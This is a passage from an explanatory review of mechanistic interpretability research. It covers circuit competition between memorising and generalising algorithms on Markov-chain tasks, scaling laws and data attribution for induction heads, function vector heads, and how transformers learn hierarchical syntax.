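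They compared the model with four reference predictors, one for each algorithm. The generalising predictors use counts from the sequence, as in the table above. Both memorising predictors average the stored transition tables, weighting each by the probability of its chain, much as the memorising predictor for regression averages stored weights. To work out these probabilities, the single-state version multiplies the long-run frequencies of the observed states in each chain, while the pair version multiplies the probabilities of the observed transitions.

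At each stage of training, Gibson and colleagues used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, to compare the model's predictions with those of each predictor. The average gave equal weight to chains from the pool and new chains, so a model had to behave like a predictor on both to count as close to it.

Memorising does better on the pool because it needs less evidence. With 128 chains, the pair-memorising predictor nears its best performance after about 100 states, and the single-state version takes about 1,000. Pair generalising needs about 10,000 states to match pair memorising, since it has to estimate every transition probability from scratch.

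At first, the trained models behaved like the single-state generalising predictor for nearly every pool size. What came next depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | Algorithms after single-state generalising |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Single-state memorising, then gradually pair memorising |
| About 94 to several thousand | Pair generalising, then pair memorising |
| Above that (predicted) | Pair generalising for good |

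### Tracing the circuits

To find the circuit for each algorithm, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a set of connections between its parts. They removed the connections one at a time to find which mattered most, then removed all the others at once. They adjusted the result by adding or dropping single connections.

The circuit for single-state generalising lies entirely in the first layer. The attention head attends evenly to the whole sequence, which gives the frequency of each state, and the feed-forward layer turns these frequencies into a prediction that is almost unaffected by the current state. Single-state memorising begins with the same averaging, but both feed-forward layers then combine the frequencies with the current state to retrieve a stored transition table.

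In both pair algorithms, the first attention head attends to the previous token. Pair generalising then uses a statistical induction head, as in Edelman and colleagues' models. The information about pairs passes through the first feed-forward layer before reaching the second attention head, although an induction head doesn't require this step.

Pair memorising works differently, through what Gibson and colleagues call an encoder-pool-decoder circuit:

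1. The first attention head and the first feed-forward layer encode each pair of neighbouring states as a list of numbers, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
2. The second attention head averages these codes over the sequence. The result, φ, is a task vector, a compact signal of which chain produced the sequence.
3. The second feed-forward layer combines φ with the current state and gives the probabilities for the next state.

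The encoder needs a feed-forward layer to preserve information about which states were paired. If the code for a pair were simply one vector for the earlier state plus another for the later state, the average code would depend only on how often each state appears in each position. A sequence with equal numbers of AB and BA would then have the same average as one with equal numbers of AA and BB. The feed-forward layer can give each pair its own code, so that the average records which pairs occurred.

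The two circuits therefore use different parts of the sequence. When the current state is A, an induction head uses only the transitions out of A. With ten states, these make up about a tenth of the sequence on average. The encoder-pool-decoder circuit uses every transition, because any of them can help identify the chain, so it needs a shorter sequence. But as long as it relies on stored tables, it can't give good predictions for a chain outside the pool.

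### Making the model use another chain

A patching test supports this account of pair memorising. Gibson and colleagues took a model trained on 128 chains, ran it on a sequence from one chain, and saved the second attention head's output at every position. They then ran the model on a sequence from another chain, replacing that head's output with the saved values. The model took the current state from the second sequence but predicted its successor from the first chain's transition table. In the example of the two small chains, the model would be given a sequence from the sticky chain but predict that B follows A 60% of the time.

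Further measurements support this conclusion. During training, task vectors from the same chain became more tightly grouped, and the information they carried about the chain's identity rose towards its maximum. Results from simple linear readouts, trained to recover either the chain's identity or the pair statistics from φ, suggested that for small enough pools φ encodes which stored chain is likely, rather than the observed transition probabilities.

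The traced circuit is less complete for models trained on larger pools of chains. With 64 or 128 chains, the traced connections weren't enough to reproduce the model's predictions well, and restoring performance took many more connections. Replacing the task vector still had the expected effect, so the averaged signal controls which chain the model uses, but the path from that signal to the prediction isn't fully known.

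The encoder-pool-decoder circuit can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a small network with only these three steps, which can't form an induction head. When the training chains were very diverse and φ had at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold all the transition probabilities between ten states, the network's predictions came close to those of the pair-generalising predictor. A wide enough full transformer showed all four algorithms even when the researchers forced its second attention head to attend evenly. Finding this circuit in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model memorises.

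### The lower boundary: which circuit forms first

Whether an induction head forms depends on whether the number of chains is above or below a boundary at about 94. Gibson and colleagues located this boundary by measuring how much attention the second head gives to positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. In 64 training runs with 94 chains, some models formed an induction head early, and the rest still had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

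Their explanation is that circuits compete, which *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) had already proposed as the cause of such transitions. Suppose the output is a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, a and b, with weights θ and 1 − θ. If circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b does, training raises θ. But θ also determines how strongly each circuit's errors affect its own parameters. When θ is 0.9, a small change in a's prediction has nine times as much effect on the output as the same change in b's, so training does much more to improve a. A circuit that becomes useful early can therefore stop the other from forming, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

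An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains are in the pool, but memorising gets slower as the number of chains increases. Single-state memorising therefore starts reducing the loss before an induction head forms if the pool is small, but not if it is larger.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how quickly each circuit formed. First, they reduced the gradient on the first head's attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing how the model computes its predictions. This delayed the induction head and roughly doubled the boundary. Separately, they gave the second feed-forward layer a signal that identified the current chain, which sped up memorising and raised the boundary about tenfold. In both experiments, the circuit they had not targeted formed at about its usual speed when it had little competition.

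The experiment with the reduced gradient is the better evidence for the role of speed, because reducing the gradient leaves the accuracy of both finished algorithms unchanged. The identity signal saves time, but it also lets the model make better predictions early in a sequence, when it would otherwise have too few states to identify the chain. The tenfold rise may therefore be partly due to memorising becoming more accurate.

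### The upper boundary: how many chains the model can store

Above the lower boundary, the induction head forms first, but pair memorising can still reach a lower training loss. The model eventually switches to pair memorising, and its predictions for new chains get worse, much as in-context learning faded in the image experiments. Gibson and colleagues propose that this switch no longer happens above a second boundary, where the model can't store enough chains for memorising to be worthwhile.

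They couldn't observe this boundary directly, because a model that still generalises might memorise after more training. One estimate came from the time between the formation of the induction head and the point where the training loss falls below that of pair generalising. This delay grew roughly in proportion to

1 / (K* − K)²

where K is the number of chains and K* is the boundary. The best fit put K* at about 7,000. Apart from a correction term in the fit, the delay would be four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000.

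The other estimate came from counting the chains each model had memorised, meaning those whose sequences it predicted clearly better than pair generalising could. Beyond about 256 chains, models memorised only some of the pool, and the share fell as the pool grew. Extrapolating that decline to a share of zero gave a boundary of about 5,000 chains. Both estimates rely on extrapolation, so their rough agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove that a permanent limit exists.

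Experiments with the small three-step network suggest that the limit comes mainly from the difficulty of retrieving the right transition table, not of recognising the chain. Adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference to the number of chains at which memorising stopped being an advantage. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut that number by a factor of about ten, and enlarging the task vector raised it steeply.

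### What starts the induction head

The lower boundary depends on when the induction head forms, so Gibson and colleagues also analysed how it starts to form. They simplified the transformer until two numbers described most of the change. δ is the first head's preference for the previous position, and β is how strongly the second head matches the current state to what the first head has stored. Both start at zero. To a first approximation, the loss falls as the product βδ grows, so neither is useful without the other. The product is also positive when both numbers are negative, so this approximation doesn't explain why both always become positive during training.

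Two small statistical biases push training in the right direction. First, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier. For random chains with ten states, the average probability is about 0.108 instead of 0.1, because some states tend to repeat themselves. Slightly more attention to the previous position therefore improves predictions immediately, and δ starts to grow.

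The second bias acts on β while the first head is still averaging over the whole sequence. Suppose B often follows A. The average at B's position is slightly more likely to contain an A, because an A has often just occurred. When the current state is A, matching it against these averages therefore gives B slightly more attention than chance would. The effect at position i is proportional to 1/i, so the total over a sequence of length N is roughly proportional to log N.

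The starting speeds of the two numbers are then

speed of β ∝ (log N) / N

speed of δ ∝ 1 / N

β grows faster and largely sets the time needed, so the formation time should be proportional to N / log N. This applies when the model predicts only the state after a complete sequence. If it predicts every state in turn, as language models do, the time should be proportional to N / (log N)². Going from 256 to 1,024 states should then take 3.2 times as long in the first case and 2.6 times as long in the second. When β and δ are large enough, they strengthen each other and the loss falls suddenly.

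To test the role of the first bias, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw. After this change, β still grew in proportion to training time, but δ grew in proportion to the square of training time, as the theory predicts when δ cannot grow until β does. The path that supplies the first bias is part of the single-state solution and is absent from the finished circuit. The single-state stage may therefore help to start the induction head, even though Edelman and colleagues found that making the single-state solution useless sped up learning overall.

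Formation time grew with sequence length as predicted in both the simplified model and a more ordinary transformer, as long as the researchers used plain gradient descent and a separate learned weight for each distance between positions. When they used the AdamW optimiser and trained the model to predict every state, formation time hardly changed with sequence length, because AdamW rescales small gradients. The prediction also failed with rotary position encoding, which represents distance by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The main model, in which the researchers measured the boundaries, uses both AdamW and rotary encoding, so this formula doesn't give its formation time.

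### Speed or complexity?

Wurgaft and colleagues explained temporary generalisation in terms of loss and complexity, without referring to circuits. Their account and the circuit-based one may often describe the same process at different levels. A larger pool of chains takes more information to store, so the memorising predictor is more complex and the memorising circuit takes longer to learn. Both accounts therefore predict that a model trained on more chains will generalise for longer before it memorises. Reddy worked on both studies, but Gibson and colleagues don't test one account against the other.

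The experiment with the reduced gradient helps distinguish them. Reducing the gradient doubled the lower boundary without changing the losses of the finished algorithms or the length of the shortest program for each. A formula based only on loss and program length would not have predicted this. Adjusting the formula's parameters might make it fit the new results, but the adjustment would then be a proxy for the speed of learning.

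Small pools of training chains raise another problem for using program length to measure complexity. A program that counts pairs is barely longer than one that counts single states, and it predicts much better. A learner that weighed only loss and program length should therefore count pairs early on, before it has enough evidence to justify storing dozens of transition tables. Transformers trained on fewer than about 94 chains skip pair counting. It is hard for a transformer because it requires coordinating two layers, which program length doesn't measure.

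The accounts also differ for very large pools. If memorising always has the lower loss, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies the model will eventually memorise any finite pool. But a storage limit may prevent a real model from ever reaching that loss. The present data can't settle this because the upper boundary is an extrapolation. The evidence for competition by speed is strongest at the lower boundary, where the researchers changed the speed directly.

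The figures of 94 and 5,000 to 7,000 chains apply only to this two-layer model with ten states. Gibson and colleagues found the same four algorithms in a range of other settings, but not in a one-layer model, which lacked both pair algorithms. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the number of chains needed for pair generalising changed greatly with the model's width and the number of states. Gibson and colleagues tested only chains in which pairs are enough, but text also contains dependencies that reach back much further than one token. They expect deeper networks to go through a further transition for each longer pattern the networks learn to use, as Edelman and colleagues' models did with triples.

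## Induction heads in models trained on real text

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in language models trained on ordinary text as well as in small laboratory models. They defined these heads by literal copying, but tried to show that the same heads account for much of a large model's in-context learning, including looser pattern-matching such as continuing a list of colours paired with objects. In their small models, in-context learning improved at about the time the heads appeared.

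That left open why ordinary text produces induction heads. Researchers don't choose the gap lengths or the number of tasks in a web corpus, so they have to measure the text, alter it, or trace a trained head back to the documents that shaped it.

### The prefix-matching score

To follow a head through training, researchers need a number that shows how far it has formed. The usual one is the prefix-matching score, which puts a number on the attention part of Olsson and colleagues' test with repeated random tokens. For n tokens followed by the same n tokens again, the score is

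(1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

where a(i, j) is the attention that the head pays from position i to position j. With n = 50, the token at position 60 also stood at position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11. A head that always puts all its attention in the right place scores 1. Researchers usually report the score of a model's best head.

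The score measures only where a head attends. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) also measured how much each head's output directly raises the model's score for the correct token, and how often the whole model predicts that token. In a sample model with 125 million parameters (adjustable weights), all these measures jumped at around the same time, though the model's accuracy rose slightly later than the others.

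### A law for when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on one billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences the model sees before each update to its weights, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They took the formation point to be the first sharp bend in the curve of the best prefix-matching score. After adding six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, they had 35 formation points and fitted

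tokens seen before the heads form = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9, which multiply to about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates of 16,384 tokens each. Three runs at this setting, with different random seeds, averaged about 3,200 updates. The difference is small given that the researchers saved their models only every 10 million tokens at this stage.

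Because both exponents are below one, the number of updates needed falls less than proportionally as batch size or context size grows. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed by 23% and raises the number of tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the context size cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of .986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which the researchers varied widely. The law still did well on a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fitting, where it accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variation.

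Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed in models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the Markov chain experiments of Park and colleagues, widening the model greatly changed which algorithm it used. The two findings are compatible because the law gives only the time at which induction heads form, not how quickly a model memorises or how much it relies on the heads once it has them.

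More surprisingly, induction heads formed after fewer updates when the context was longer, whereas several studies of artificial tasks found that longer sequences delay them. Aoyama and colleagues think that longer contexts have three effects on real text: each update covers more tokens, each sequence contains more repeated pairs, and the token to copy becomes harder to find. The first two help the heads form and seem to outweigh the third until the context is very long. In runs with a batch size of 128, the heads did form later at the largest context sizes, so the law may break down there. At a context size of 1,024, batches larger than 64 gave a higher final loss even though they didn't delay the heads, so forming the heads early is not a goal in itself.

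### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which rarely contain the same pair of tokens twice. To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context size fixed and selected pieces of web text so that a chosen share contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the score rose more steeply and ended higher. The rise also tended to start earlier, but this correlation (−0.64) was not statistically significant. A larger set of models might have confirmed an effect.

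They then replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a text contains a repeated pair with two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, so that the model has a chance to use an earlier occurrence.
- Reliability is the share of those chances in which the token that followed last time follows again.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10. Two of these four are followed by the same token as before: A by B, and E by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F has nothing after it, so the reliability is 2/4.

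To control both quantities, the researchers generated artificial text from a table of which token tends to follow which in web text. The first half of each 64-token sequence had no repeats, and the second half had the frequency and reliability they wanted. They trained 60 models, each on a different combination of the two.

Whether an induction head formed depended more on how reliably a repeated token was followed by the same token as before than on how often tokens repeated. A head formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and 90% of those had the same next token as before. None formed when 90% were repeats and only 10% of those had the same next token, although repeated pairs were equally common in the two datasets. This is probably because copying gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten in the second dataset, so training does little to strengthen it.

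The boundary that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to these results is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

On this curve, the predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5. At a frequency of 0.1 the reliability has to reach 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.9 it has to reach only 0.16. The max-sum ratio from the copying task depends on the distance between repeats, whereas these two quantities ignore distance, and anyone can measure them in an ordinary corpus. Aoyama and colleagues did so for four large text collections. For 64-token pieces, divided into tokens as for GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI), the averages compare with the boundary as follows:

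| Text collection | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability needed at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 (web pages) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The formula predicts strong induction heads only for the Pile. Yet the models in the first experiment were trained on CC100 and formed induction heads with 64-token contexts, so the boundary from artificial text doesn't apply directly to real text. All the repeats in the artificial text fell in the second half of the sequence, and correcting for this reduces the discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it.

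Average reliability probably leaves out differences between passages that matter for forming induction heads. In CC100, reliability varies so much between pieces of text that its standard deviation exceeds its mean. Some passages repeat names and phrases constantly and others hardly at all, whereas every token in the artificial text had the same chance of repeating. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether this uniform rate is a reasonable approximation of real language. A model may need only a minority of very repetitive passages to form an induction head.

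### Categories and word frequencies

Aoyama and colleagues also varied the table that generates the text. They built nine tables with different combinations of three properties:

- With local dependency, the current token affects which token comes next. Without it, every token has the same successors.
- With categories, tokens fall into groups whose members have similar successors, as nouns or verbs do.
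- The marginal distribution, meaning how common each token is overall, was uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian.

When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, every table with local dependency produced induction heads, regardless of categories or marginal distribution, and when both were 0.1, none did. Categories and the marginal distribution made a difference only near the boundary between these outcomes. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only with the table that combined local dependency, categories and a Zipfian distribution, which is the table most like natural language. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had found that a Zipfian distribution helps image models combine learning from context with memory, but in these experiments the distribution affected whether heads formed only when the evidence for copying was weak.

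Models trained on tables without local dependency never reached a high prefix-matching score, even with heavy repetition. Some of them still copied successfully, so a low score doesn't prove that a model can't copy from context. The models that copied contained heads whose output favoured the right token. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that these heads may copy by another mechanism.

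### Tracing a head back to its training data

Aoyama and colleagues changed the statistics of a whole dataset. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead looked for the individual training samples that push a particular head to form. They used influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating what would happen if one training sample counted slightly more, without training the model again. The influence of a sample z on some measured quantity f is

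−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the rate at which the loss on z changes with each weight. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. H describes how sharply the loss over the training data curves, and dividing by it shrinks movements that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. The first factor, ∇f, converts the remaining movement of the weights into a change in f.

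Suppose a model has a single parameter, ∇L(z) is −0.2, the curvature is 4 and ∇f is 3. The influence is −3 × (−0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.15, so giving z more weight would increase f. If the curvature were 8, the influence would be half as large.

Researchers usually take f to be the loss on a test text and include all the model's weights. Chen, Luo and Pan narrowed the calculation to one attention head:

1. They trained small Pythia models, saving them often, and picked out a strong induction head and the stretch of training in which it formed.
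2. They defined f as the amount by which that head's output directly raises the score of the token to be copied, on repeated random sequences.
3. They calculated the influence of every training sample in that stretch, about 0.8 to 1.2 million samples per model, using only the weights of the chosen head.
4. They trained the model again with up to 10% of the samples changed, either ignoring the most influential ones or feeding them in a second time. Everything else, including the order of the data, stayed the same.

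Restricting the calculation to one head makes it feasible and filters out samples that are merely difficult for the whole model. But the influence score then misses indirect effects, such as when a sample strengthens the previous-token head and so helps the induction head that depends on it. The derivation also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is not true of a head that is still forming. The ranking is therefore only an informed guess until retraining confirms it.

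### Which samples speed the heads up

The retraining confirmed this in models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Ignoring the influential samples delayed or weakened the induction head, and repeating them made it form earlier. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random samples made little difference. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

Many of the top-ranked samples would look like rubbish to a human reader. They included mathematical papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language with recurring commands, and files in XML, a format that wraps each item of data in similar tags. Others were program code, database records and long strings of meaningless repeated characters. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of total influence. Samples chosen for one induction head had about ten times as much influence on other induction heads as on unrelated heads, so they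 support induction heads in general.

Chen, Luo and Pan made a comparison set that matched the influential samples in source, predictability, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. It had less effect than the samples picked by influence score. The scores must therefore reflect something more than the number of short repeats, though the experiments don't identify what.

For two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the researchers calculated influence but didn't retrain. The most influential samples repeated a structure more often than exact words, as in tables of months and values or lists of phrases that share a template. This may mean that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract repetition, but nobody has tested this by changing the training data of a model that size.

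### Timing and final strength

The influential samples mainly affected when the heads formed. Models trained without those samples and models trained with extra copies of them eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores. The influential samples were spread evenly through the data, with no cluster just before the jump in the score. Chen, Luo and Pan also replaced the influential samples in a 100-step stretch with influential samples from earlier or later in training, and the replacements worked well too. A head can therefore form suddenly without a sudden change in the data. Chen, Luo and Pan propose that pressure to copy builds steadily from the whole corpus until the head forms.

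In a more drastic test, they ignored a random 95% of the samples during the critical stretch, and the score still rose. A random 5% of the data has the same proportion of LaTeX and XML as the full set, so the model saw less data, but the data was just as repetitive. The effective batch size fell from 1,024 sequences to about 51. If they had done this from the start of training, Aoyama and colleagues' law would predict that induction heads would still form, but about three times later.

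The two studies seem to disagree about repetition, since Aoyama and colleagues found that it affected how steeply the score rises but not when the rise starts. Much of this disagreement may be a matter of definition, because a steeper rise also reaches any given level sooner. The studies differ more clearly in how much repetition they removed. Aoyama and colleagues could make it so scarce or unreliable that no head formed, while Chen, Luo and Pan removed at most a tenth of the samples, leaving at least half of the positive influence in place. Repetition in the training data can therefore determine both whether a head forms and how soon, and the effect on timing is more visible when repetition is plentiful.

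The law's formula gives about 390 updates for Pythia's batch and context sizes, but the 14-million-parameter model's score rose between updates 1,200 and 2,000. Larger Pythia models were faster. The smallest Pythia model that Aoyama and colleagues studied had 70 million parameters, so the law's independence from model size may not extend to much smaller models.

### Generating text that builds the head

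Chen, Luo and Pan then created influential data synthetically. They took the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model and had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, describe the template behind each, which gave about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each pattern to generate new samples to insert into training.

| Model size | Score without added data | Score with generated data |
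|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

These scores come from the end of the period in which the heads form, so they reflect how far the heads had developed by then, not how high the scores could eventually go. The largest model gained more from the smallest model's patterns than from its own, which raised its score only to 0.521. Generated data worked better than real influential samples in small amounts, but the real samples worked better at 100,000, probably because the generated text kept reusing the same templates. Neither loss on ordinary text nor recall of facts got detectably worse.

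### What induction heads do for in-context learning

When the induction heads in these experiments formed earlier or later, in-context learning shifted with them. Chen, Luo and Pan regard this as direct causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' view. They used nearly the same measure of in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues, based on how much lower the loss is late in a text than near its start. They acknowledge another possible explanation for the link, which is that a sample full of long-range repetition may also train other parts of the model to use distant text.

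Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion by measuring few-shot learning instead, in which a model sees a few worked examples and has to solve a new one. For instance, after "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should answer "slow". A pure induction head can't help here, because "slow" hasn't appeared in the text.

The alternative to induction heads is the function vector head, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these heads, researchers record a head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head must carry information about the task.

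Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each measure. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The two properties were still related, since function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

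Because of this correlation, removing heads can give a misleading picture of what they do. Removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared any that were also top function vector heads, accuracy in models above one billion parameters fell only about as much as it did with random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely. The gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were about equal.

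The token-loss measure gave the opposite result. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using one name for two abilities: predicting the later parts of a long text, which induction heads help with, and picking up a task from examples, which relies on function vector heads.

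The same distinction limits what the retraining experiments show. Chen, Luo and Pan did not measure few-shot accuracy, and their models were small. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss measure no more than removing random heads did. The improvement Chen, Luo and Pan saw may therefore be partly due to other effects of the repetitive text.

Induction heads might still matter indirectly for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads and lose that behaviour as they develop the new one, while no heads changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, text that makes induction heads form sooner could also affect few-shot learning later in training, but no one has tested this yet.

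### Phrases that follow the same pattern

Ordinary text contains few lists of questions and answers, so it is unclear how training on it teaches models few-shot learning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed that models learn it from pairs of similar phrases. A medical article might contain "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some lines later, "infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases have similar wording followed by a year, so they resemble two examples of one task.

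To find such pairs automatically, the researchers took a trained language model and gave it one training step on the earlier phrase. They then checked whether the last word of the later phrase had become more likely. The strength of the pair is

log (probability after the step) − log (probability before it)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the strength is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Like an influence function, the strength measures how learning from one piece of text affects the prediction of another. To save computation, the researchers took each step on a group of earlier phrases at once, so the method locates the later phrase precisely but the earlier one only roughly.

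Researchers continued training GPT-2 models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on text containing pairs of similar phrases. In each pair, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token. Few-shot accuracy fell by 51% relative to models trained on the intact text, while replacing the same number of tokens at random places lowered it by only 2%. Accuracy still dropped when the researchers left out pairs that repeated the same words, so literal repetition is not the only source of few-shot ability. The two phrases in a pair were on average 343 tokens apart.

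The 51% figure probably overstates how much a model would lose if it had never seen parallel phrases, because the random tokens also penalize the model for following the pattern they remove. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose this method because their models had already learned from parallel phrases and had to unlearn the pattern. Training from scratch on altered text would be a cleaner test, but was too expensive.

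### Copying against common continuations

A model with working induction heads may still not predict the token they copy. After "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", the context points to "Mary", but "the" is a very common word after "to" in English. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) studied this conflict using artificial sequences in which both common word pairs and context affect the next token. Feed-forward layers tended to learn the common continuation, while attention layers learned to use the context. The paper's theoretical analysis attributes this difference to gradient noise, and experiments that removed parts of Pythia models showed a similar split on simple reasoning tasks. A model may therefore answer wrongly because a frequent word pair outweighs the induction head's output, even when the head copies correctly.

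## Sentence structure: word order or hierarchy

An induction head matches tokens without regard to grammar, but many grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases. The sentences that illustrate these rules often also fit a simpler rule about word order. Researchers have studied this ambiguity mainly through the task of turning English statements into questions.

### The question-formation test

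To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, English speakers move an auxiliary verb (a helper such as "does" or "don't") to the front. Two rules pick the right one. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause and ignores "do", which belongs to the relative clause "that do wait". The rules disagree only when a relative clause on the subject puts another auxiliary first:

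| Rule | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like those in the right-hand column, yet all of them learn the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate bias towards it. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested which neural networks have such a bias. They generated sentences from a small artificial grammar with 75 words. A marker after each statement indicates whether the network should turn it into a question or repeat it. In training, statements with a relative clause on the subject appear only as statements to repeat,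 never as statements to turn into questions.

The score is the share of test questions that begin with the main clause's auxiliary. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that guesses among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" scores about 25%.

### Which networks and which training objective

McCoy and colleagues found that small design changes could switch recurrent networks between relying on word order and relying on hierarchy. With one type of attention, a network built from gated recurrent units had a median score of 78%, while one built from the closely related long short-term memory units scored 5%. Scores for a single design ranged from 17% to 90% when only the random seed changed.

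A network may choose the right auxiliary without favoring hierarchical rules in general, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task, changing "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). Every network that read sentences word by word followed the linear rule on this task. Only a network whose connections followed each sentence's correct grammatical tree chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks, with scores of 99% and 94%. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%.

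Early studies found that transformers also learned the linear rule. A later study found that they could switch to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training examples. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to the training objective. The early studies trained transformers to predict only the output, given the statement, while the later one used language modelling, which also trains the model to predict each word of the statement.

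Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks, and only language modelling did well on all of them. On English questions it averaged about 75% over five runs, some of which reached 100%. The best alternative, which used the same kind of transformer but left the statement out of the loss, reached 60%, and only in its most favourable setting. Recurrent networks also moved towards the hierarchical rule under language modelling, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

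### When the hierarchical rule is simpler

Moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule, but a language model has to predict whole sentences. Ahuja and colleagues asked which grammar gives the simplest account of all the words, using a task where the model only has to make verbs agree with nouns. They scored each grammar by

log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar)

where the first term is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the data better. They did this for a dataset with 120 sentence types and one with 12. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb.

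| Grammar | Score with 120 types | Score with 12 types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of every sentence type | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any category may follow any other | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the linear grammar fits slightly better, but it needs 63 rules, while the hierarchical grammar needs 38. With 12 types, the data are too uniform to justify either grammar, and one with almost no structure scores highest. Consistent with these results, transformers trained on 120 types preferred sentences that follow the hierarchical rule, while those trained on 12 had no preference.

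Two datasets can show only a correlation. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that models also favour the simpler option early in training. If so, transformers should start with the hierarchical rule, but they usually follow the linear one first. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) raise this delay as an objection and also point out that runs on the same data often end differently. They looked for the cause in the training sentences.

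### Which sentences teach the hierarchical rule

Qin and colleagues kept the 50,000 training questions and changed the statements the model had to repeat. In a right-branching statement, the relative clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". In a centre-embedded statement, it interrupts the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The researchers trained six-layer transformers by language modelling, using 50 random seeds per dataset.

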